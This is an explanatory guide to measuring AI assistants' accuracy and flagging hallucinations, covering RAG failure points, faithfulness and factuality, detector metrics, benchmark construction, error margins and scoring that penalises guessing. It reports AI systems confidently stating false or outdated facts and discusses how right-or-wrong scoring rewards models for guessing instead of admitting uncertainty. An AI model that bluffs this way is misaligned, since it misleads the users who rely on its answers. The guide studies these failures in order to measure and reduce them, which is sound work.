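# How to Measure the Accuracy of AI Assistants and Flag Their Hallucinations

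## What can go wrong in an AI answer, and the terms used to describe it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text they receive. Their answers are usually fluent whether or not the content is right, so readers can seldom tell a false answer from a true one by its tone. A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the documents it was working from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that the word came from computer vision, where it first had the favourable sense of filling in plausible detail that an image lacked.

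Such errors occur in everyday use. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists grade more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants about the news. A fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information, and a third had serious sourcing problems. In one of the simpler failures, reported by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him.

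### From a question to a cited answer

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and an early version of the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever turned the question x and every passage z into lists of numbers, q(x) and d(z), and scored each passage by the inner product d(z)·q(x), which is high when the two lists are similar. A language model then received the question with each of the top-scoring passages, and the system weighted the possible answers by the passages' scores.

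Current systems usually have more steps. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built one on a common industry pattern and tested it on documents from finance, law and medicine. A useful example to follow through the process is their question about which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer prison sentence. The correct answer is Price, who received eight years to Torres's four, and the system needs both figures to answer correctly.

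The assistant first turns the question into a search query. A query that mentioned only Torres would probably miss Price's sentence. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) classes this as a search error, along with queries that are too vague or rest on an unsupported assumption. It distinguishes search errors from retriever errors, in which a sound query fails to find the evidence.

The system searches documents that software has already split into chunks, and splitting can separate a fact from the name that identifies it. When Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, it missed the chunk with the answer because that chunk used "the country" instead of its name. Price's sentence would be just as hard to find in a chunk that used only "the defendant".

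Next, a second model, the reranker, reorders the chunks by relevance and passes on only the best. The Price question failed at this step. The search had found the right chunk, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The assistant replied that Torres had the longer sentence, but added that the text it had received did not mention Price's.

The chunks that get through form the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers. None of the earlier steps checks whether that text is true or up to date, so they could let through a judgment that an appeal court has since overturned. The context may also lack the answer. The right reply is then an abstention, in which the system declines to answer or admits that it does not know. When Leung and colleagues asked their system how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised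 nothing, although the context contained no information about this. Models often guess like this, partly because many tests give no credit for abstaining.

The model can write the wrong answer even when its context contains all the necessary information. When comparing two companies, the same system put a change of directors in December 2021 before one in October 2021. Similarly, an assistant could have both prison sentences in its context and still name the wrong defendant.

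The last step attaches citations, which can fail separately from the answer. A 2026 New York Times article, syndicated in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, collected examples from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For the question of when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. Another Overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

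Fabrication may account for only a small share of wrong answers. Leung and colleagues used a language model to sort 832 wrong answers by type, and it put only 34 mainly under fabricated content, compared with 229 under missed retrieval. The sorting was rough, since the model's labels for the type of error matched human labels only about 40% of the time, but the gap is wide.

### Faithfulness and factuality

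The Price answer was false because the context was incomplete, while the Yo-Yo Ma answer was false even though the evidence was one click away. Two terms are needed to distinguish such cases. Faithfulness, which vendors also call groundedness, means that the context supports the answer, even if the context is false. Factuality means that the answer is true of the world.

An answer can pass or fail on each count, which gives four combinations. Ji and colleagues give an example about an Ebola vaccine, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives one about the founding of Google. Gizmodo gives one about bird flu from the EBU study.

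| Combination | What the context contains | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | Approval came in 2019 |
| Supported but false | A BBC article from 2006 about a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford | A trial is under way in Oxford now |
| Unsupported but true | Google's founding was in 2001 | Google's founding was in 1998 |
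| Unsupported and false | US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | Approval came in 2021 |

Supported but false answers are hard to catch by checking an assistant against its own sources, because the answer matches them. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship that he had supposedly won. A day later, according to the Miami Herald article, Google was listing him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Sources can also mislead because they are old. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 assessment by the British fact-checking charity, describes chatbots presenting outdated information as current. The bird flu case is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A checker with only the article's text would find support for the answer, but one that also had the date could reasonably object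 that a report from 2006 does not support a claim about the present.

Unsupported but true answers arise because a model also draws on what it learned in training. In one test set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that later models were right 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. However, when Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), more than 90% of the material that the summaries added from outside the article was wrong. Those models were small by today's standards, and they were summarizing rather than answering questions. A lack of support is therefore a reason to check a claim, and how strong a reason depends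 on the model and the task.

Whether adding true information that is not in the source counts as a fault depends on the use. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge in a summary if it is correct. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance is very low in summarisation and higher in open conversation. Someone summarising a patient's records would presumably want every statement to come from them.

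A headline figure can vary considerably depending on which term it measures. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of 1,609 AI Overviews by Oumi, a company that has built its own hallucination detector. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. The other 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question, but it checked support for every claim in the Overview. It compared those claims with the passages Google cited because it could not know what context the model had received. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore have had support in text that readers could not see, which is still a problem for readers but a different one from the model ignoring its context.

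### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Researchers often divide unfaithful answers into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the context, as when the Ebola summary gives 2021 instead of 2019. An extrinsic error is a statement that the context can neither confirm nor refute, so it can be true. Their example is a summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the source does not mention China. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in much the same way.

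Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic errors before Ji and colleagues did, and they went by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds something new. One of their systems, summarising an article about the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. They count this error as intrinsic because "Khan", "London" and "mayor" all occur in the article. Under the definitions of Ji and colleagues it would be extrinsic, because it is unclear from the article whether Khan had ever been mayor.

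*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) departs further, although Ji worked on both papers. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. The paper makes this distinction because stale knowledge can be fixed by supplying newer information, whereas the remedy for invention may be to teach the model to abstain. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to apply this definition, and the user is misinformed whether or not the answer counts as a hallucination.

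Two other usages are common enough to cause trouble. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) replace "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". The latter includes self-contradiction, such as going from 2x = 8 to x = 3. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes errors by what a checker needs to detect them. The input and output are enough for an intrinsic error, while an extrinsic one requires outside information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that comparing results across test sets therefore "partly compares definitions rather than methods". Before using a published hallucination rate, it is worth checking whether the graders compared the answers with the context, the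 training data or the world.

### Error rates, flags and the basic measures

A detector is an automatic method that scores an answer's risk of hallucination. Some detectors compare the answer with its sources, and others use signs of the model's uncertainty. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the system raises a flag, which may be a warning to the user or some other action. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a detector might flag 25 of the 100.

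| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In an example with 100 answers, 20 are wrong, and a detector flags 15 of those along with 10 right answers. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong (20%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong (15 of 25, or 60%). Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags (10 of 80, or 12.5%). F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

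All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The detector orders 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them correctly, because it flags the wrong answer and not the right one. It orders 5 × 10 = 50 backwards. In the other 500, both answers fall on the same side of the threshold, so ranking them requires the underlying scores. From the table alone, we can tell only that the AUROC is between about 0.66 and 0.97.

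Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks 800 answers of which only 40 are wrong, it catches 30 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so its precision falls from 60% to 24%. The test sets that Chen and colleagues compare have base rates from 29% to 50%, some of them artificial. For their own set, which has a base rate of 35%, they picked questions on which a model's answer had little overlap with the correct one. A precision figure from such a set will not apply to an assistant that is wrong one time in twenty.

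Measuring how often an assistant is wrong differs from flagging a single wrong answer. To measure the error rate, a tester takes a sample of questions, compares each reply with a reference answer (the one the test treats as correct), and counts the failures. The marking can contain mistakes as long as the tester knows how often each kind occurs. In the example, counting flags would put the error rate at 25%, which is too high. But a tester who knew the detector's recall and false-alarm rate could find the correct number of wrong answers, w, by solving 0.75w + 0.125(100 − w) = 25, which gives w = 20.

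A user can't tell from that calculation whether a particular answer is right. Ten of the 25 flagged answers are right and five of the unflagged ones are wrong, but the calculation doesn't identify which. A detector in everyday use also has to work without a reference answer, because a user who already had one would have little reason to ask the question.

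## Building a set of test questions and scoring the answers

Full Fact's 2026 benchmark is a good introduction to building a test because it is small and the charity published its questions, reference answers and analysis. For ten weeks, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

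The markers used five criteria. Factuality covered whether the claims were true and represented the evidence correctly. Timeliness covered whether the information was current. Transparency covered sources and admissions of uncertainty. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded. Civic responsibility meant being balanced on questions that matter to democracy and not amplifying misinformation.

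The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some answers gave an outdated policy or figure, and several models gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. The models attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one failed to give a coherent answer. A tester who asked only about stable facts, and asked each question only once, would have missed most of these problems.

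### Choosing the questions

The best source of questions is a random sample of what users ask, because accuracy on that sample estimates the accuracy users get. Public benchmarks usually select their questions differently. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite from Google, draws on questions that reflect the interests of many users but keeps only those that are hard for models. This helps to distinguish good models from each other, but their scores will be lower than their accuracy in everyday use.

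If an assistant serves different groups, the sample needs enough questions from each. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 25 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's news from each of six regional BBC News services. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for Hindi, a gap that an overall figure would not show.

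A random sample may contain few questions that have no answer, so the tester should add some on purpose. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports results on five kinds from AbstentionBench, a benchmark from Meta:

- The answer is unknown ("Who will win the 2050 World Cup?").
- The premise is false ("Why did Britain leave NATO?").
- The question is subjective ("What is the best Beatles album?").
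- Context is missing ("How old was she when she wrote it?").
- The intent is unclear ("Tell me about Mercury", which could be the planet or the metal).

The assistant should correct a false premise in a question, and the right reply to an unclear question may be to ask what the user means. The reference answer has to specify which replies count as correct.

Test writers also need to look for questions whose answers have recently changed. The British consumer group Which? found Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoting capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT sending people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists. Tax tables, benefit rates, office-holders and closed services are good sources of such questions. Rumours are another useful source of test questions. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content and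 false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation even after the charity had published articles about those claims and fakes.

These additions change the mix of questions, so the tester should report their scores separately or weight them by their share of real use. Suppose an assistant correctly handles 92% of ordinary questions and 50% of unanswerable ones, which make up 5% of real use. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 90%. An unweighted test with equal numbers of each would give 71%.

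### Writing the reference answers

Each reference answer should carry a date, a source and any caveats that a correct reply must include. The errors Full Fact found in answers about the UK's four nations show why the caveats matter. If the reference answer had given only England's rule, a marker would have passed a chatbot that applied that rule to the whole UK. It helps to list the points an answer must contain and the statements that would make it wrong.

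Benchmark builders often word questions so that the answer cannot change. The FACTS researchers accepted only questions about static facts and questions that include a date, such as who was US president in 1995. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A software agent revised the test's ambiguous questions and deleted those it could not repair. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

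Specifying a date in each question makes marking easier, but users rarely phrase their questions so carefully, and a set made up only of such questions cannot test whether an assistant gives outdated answers. A company testing its own assistant should therefore keep some questions about the present and recheck their reference answers before every round.

The marking rules also need to specify how exact an answer must be. Under Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions, 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million gets only partial credit when the reference answer is 28 million. If two people mark some of the same answers independently, their disagreements will expose inconsistencies like this one. Rules are also harder to adjust to suit particular answers if they are written before anyone has seen the answers.

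### Repeating, rephrasing and holding back questions

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Repeating questions matters even when they are easy. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that repeats questions on subjects such as school arithmetic and basic reading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, answering correctly every time on just over 92% of the question families. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Average accuracy lies between these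 two measures, which can be far apart. An assistant with an independent 95% chance of being right on each try would get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time. Testers should report both the average accuracy and the share of questions that the assistant always gets right.

Rephrasing a question shows whether a correct answer depends on the wording. All versions must have the same reference answer, so a paraphrase can't drop a date or place that the answer depends on. It also helps to repeat questions several times on one day as well as across days. If an answer changes between Sunday and Monday, the cause could be chance, an update to the model or a change in the web pages it retrieved. Same-day repeats show how much of the variation is chance.

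Finally, some questions should stay private. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce the answers without being any more reliable on other questions. Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of their original 6,000 questions. Comparing scores on the public and private questions helps check for leaks. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that publication had helped them.

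Full Fact, by contrast, promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, so outsiders can dispute a reference answer or a mark. But developers could tune their models to the 22 published questions before later rounds. Writing new questions for each round, as the Stanford researchers did daily, reduces that risk but makes changes over time harder to track. Using a fixed public set alongside a changing private one would make it possible to track changes while reducing the risk of tuning.

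### How many questions are enough

An accuracy figure from a sample has a margin of error. Suppose an assistant gets 180 of 200 questions right. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a share p of n questions, a standard version called the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

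If an assistant answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 85% to 93%. That result is compatible with an advertised accuracy of 86% or 92%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

An assistant that answers 300 independent questions without an error could still have an error rate near 1%. If its true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 1%. With the same 5% threshold, the upper limit on the error rate after n questions without an error is about 3/n.

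These margins matter most for small subgroups. The 600 public AA-Omniscience questions cover 42 topics, or about 14 questions per topic. An assistant that got 7 of 14 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 27% to 73%. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the public set for results by topic.

When two assistants answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. If the first gets 180 of 200 right and the second gets 172, they might differ on 20 questions, with the first right on 14 of them and the second right on 6. Two equally good assistants would split 20 such questions at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the four-percentage-point lead is weak evidence that the first is better.

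All these calculations assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Full Fact's schedule of 22 questions over 70 days would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but a chatbot that gets the rule for asylum support wrong once will probably get it wrong on most days. If the correctness of answers to the same question has a correlation of ρ, then m questions asked k times each are equivalent to about mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent answers. The 1,540 answers are therefore equivalent to about 43 independent answers if ρ = 0.5, and 22 if ρ = 1.

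Even if the 22 questions were a random sample and a chatbot got every one right every day, it could still be wrong on as many as 13% of questions of that kind. The daily repeats are good evidence about consistency. Full Fact's findings about particular failures do not depend on sample size, but an overall accuracy percentage would. The simplest remedy is to average the repeats for each question, then calculate the confidence interval from the number of questions.

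### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this is a large part of why models keep hallucinating. They start with the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage.

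Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Developers who select models by their scores will therefore choose a model that always guesses over an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still score an abstention below an answer containing a hallucination.

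Their remedy is to state a required level of confidence, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only above the stated confidence. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper's text gives 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

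Consider two systems that each receive 100 questions, with t = 0.75.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| System B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 55 − 3 × 10 = 25 |

System A is more accurate, but system B scores 85 points higher once errors are penalised. A could be the same model as B, with B's 35 abstentions replaced by 5 right guesses and 30 wrong ones. The two systems tie when the penalty for an error is a sixth of a point, which corresponds to t = 1/7. A is the better choice only for someone willing to act on answers that have less than about a 14% chance of being right. Someone looking for ideas to check might accept those odds, but hardly anyone asking about a drug dose would.

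The weak point of the scheme is the choice of t. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies with the use and the user. They propose stating the threshold explicitly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because otherwise the appropriate level of caution is unclear and no single model will be best. System A's score of −60 would be too harsh if its instructions had told it to make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison. Their scheme still treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong dose is more serious than a wrong birthday.

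Penalties for wrong answers can also favor a system that never answers. Such a system scores zero, while one that does answer scores above zero only if more than a share t of its attempted answers are right. Tests that credit abstention therefore need to measure excessive caution. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores the abstentions, which requires knowing how the system would have answered if forced. If B's forced answers would have matched A's, then 30 of its 35 abstentions (86%) avoided an error and the other five withheld a correct answer. B would also have abstained on 30 of the 40 questions (75%) it would have got wrong.

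### How three public benchmarks are built and scored

AA-Omniscience penalizes errors by a fixed amount. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. AA-Omniscience tested the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard. The models under test have no documents or search tools, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and some of its grades are wrong.

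The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, which corresponds to t = 0.5. On this measure, system A would score 20 and system B 45. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

Scores have risen sharply since. On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that the new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once. The margin of error on the 79% is therefore about 1.5 points either way, so the one-point gaps between Fable's settings (79%, 78% and 77%) could be due to the choice of questions.

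SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, also tests what a model knows without search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleaned the set down to 1,000 questions, rewrote some of them, and improved the instructions for the automatic grader. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on this version, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

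The original SimpleQA used an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F1 score for detectors uses the same formula with different quantities. System A scores 60% and system B 67%, so B again ranks higher. The F-score still rewards some guessing, because one more guess raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current score. B would therefore gain by answering whenever it was more than 33% sure.

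The FACTS suite is broader, with four tests that cover questions about images, recall without search, answering with search, and answering from a supplied document. The FACTS Score is the average of the four. An average can hide a large weakness, so the document test score alone is more useful for choosing a model for document work. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced that test, which measures faithfulness to the document in long answers, whereas the AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA figures above measure factuality in short answers.

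*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 1,719 examples, 859 of them private. The documents came from fields such as medicine, law and finance and were up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Three language models from different companies judged every answer, checking first that it properly addressed the request and then that the document supported it. Without the first check, a model could score well with a short, vague answer that made few claims that could be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial results with 83.6%.

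### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

Two testers can count the same wrong answers and report very different hallucination rates if they divide by different totals. Systems A and B from the earlier example show how large the difference can be.

| Wrong answers as a share of | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Questions attempted | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |
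| Questions not answered correctly | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |

*KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated responses by the total number of responses. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but Llama abstained more often and had a hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions that a model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions. Its method would give rates of 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma on the same results.

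The Artificial Analysis rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one. Readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. The same article lists it among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the total (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

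Mistaking the hallucination rate for the share of all questions a model got wrong always makes the model look worse than it is, and the distortion grows with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because that 12% is divided by the 21% it did not answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate of 26% in November 2025, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

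A very low hallucination rate can also come from a model that rarely answers. In a June 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). A model that small can store few facts, so it presumably got its low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Publishing the counts of correct, partial, wrong and unattempted answers avoids this confusion because readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

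## Finding where a retrieval-augmented answer failed

A developer can see from an accuracy figure how often a RAG system fails, but not what to repair. The search may have missed the right document, the document may have been out of date, or the model may have misused good evidence. To find out which, a tester needs a record of the context retrieved for each answer. The tester also has to check the parts of an answer separately, since a long answer is usually right in some places and wrong in others.

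### Checking an answer claim by claim

The standard method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Find the evidence that bears on each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the evidence.
4. Add up the labels.

The labeller can be a person, a language model or a smaller model trained to check whether evidence supports a claim. The evidence can be the context, the cited pages, a reference answer or the web, and each choice measures something different.

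*TriQua* (2026), which proposes a newer method of this kind, credits the approach to FActScore, a 2023 method that scores an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, then searches Google for evidence. Later methods have mostly kept the four steps and tried to improve how answers are split into claims.

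Suppose a shop's customer asks how to return a kettle bought online and what refund to expect. The system retrieves five chunks, including one from last year's help page but none from the current page, which sets a 30-day limit and a £4 postage charge. The answer contains ten claims, eight of them with a citation.

| Claim in the answer | True? | In the context? | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
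| 1. You have 60 days to return it | No | Yes (old page) | Yes |
| 2. You need the order number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. You can return it to any store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. You can return it by post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The postage label is in your online account | Yes | Yes | No (cites store opening hours) |
| 6. Postage costs £3 | No | Yes (old page) | Yes |
| 7. The refund goes to your original card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
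| 8. The refund takes up to ten days | Yes | Yes | No citation |
| 9. You also get the delivery charge back | No | No | No (page does not mention it) |
| 10. You can exchange it for another model | Yes | No | No citation |

The reference answer has nine points. Six match claims 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The other three are the 30-day limit, the £4 charge and a rule that the kettle must be unused. The context includes that rule, but the answer leaves it out. The main measures are then as follows.

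| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Reference points that the context contains | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Retrieval precision | Retrieved chunks that contain a reference point | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Faithfulness | Claims that the context supports | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Correctness (precision) | Claims that are true | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Correctness (recall) | Reference points that the answer contains | 6 of 9 (67%) |
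| Citation precision | Citations that support their claim | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Citation recall | Claims needing support that have a supporting citation | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Two of the three false claims, 1 and 6, are faithful to the context and correctly cited. A developer who saw only the faithfulness score would probably tell the model to use only the context, which would remove the false claim 9 but also the true claim 10. Replacing the old help page with the current one would correct claims 1 and 6, raising the share of true claims from 70% to 90% while faithfulness stayed at 80%.

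Search engineers often measure retrieval by document instead of by claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, lists precision@k and recall@k among the usual measures. Precision@k is the share of the top k results that are relevant, and recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top k. Calculating recall@k requires knowing every relevant document in the collection. Counting reference points avoids that work but needs a complete reference answer.

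### How splitting goes wrong

An extracted claim can lack the context that made the original true. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith's comments about regulation in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If the extracted claim omits the podcast and its subject, a checker may find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false. People often disagree about how much context a claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether the missing context changes the checker's verdict.

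Splitting an answer into separate claims is especially likely to distort medical advice, which often depends on conditions. *MedScore* (2025) lists dropped conditions among the errors it found when a language model split medical answers using FActScore's method. Reducing "ibuprofen is suitable unless you have a stomach ulcer" to "ibuprofen is suitable" would make sound advice bad before anyone checked it.

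Trivial claims also distort the score. If a splitter also extracted from the kettle answer that the shop sells kettles, has stores and accepts returns, the share of true claims would rise from 7 of 10 to 10 of 13, or 77%, although the answer was the same. Repeated claims can raise the score if they are true or lower it if they are false. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that hypothetical examples and other unverifiable content can lower the score unfairly. Some methods therefore filter out such content first.

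A score based only on what an answer contains can't detect omissions. An assistant that told the customer only to have the order number ready would score 100%. SAFE's developers therefore combined precision with a recall term that rises until the answer contains a chosen number of supported facts. This discourages very short answers but doesn't measure whether the facts are the important ones. A reference answer is better for that. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of Google's AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care, in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards, an omission that could occur even if every claim in an Overview were true and well cited.

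The splitter can also miss claims in the answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had two people check the splitting of 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the splitter had missed 273 facts, about 17% of those in the Overviews. Testers seldom report this check, and without it they cannot know whether the claims they scored are typical of the answer.

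### Reading the scores together

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High faithfulness, low correctness, low retrieval recall | The search missed the evidence, or the collection lacks it | Look for the missing fact by hand, then fix the search or add the document |
| High faithfulness, low correctness, and the false claims match a retrieved page | The source is wrong or out of date | Correct, date or remove the page |
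| High retrieval recall, but the answer omits many reference points | The model overlooks evidence it received | Change the instructions or use a stronger model |
| High retrieval recall, low retrieval precision, and errors drawn from irrelevant chunks | Too much distracting text | Improve the reranker or pass on fewer chunks |
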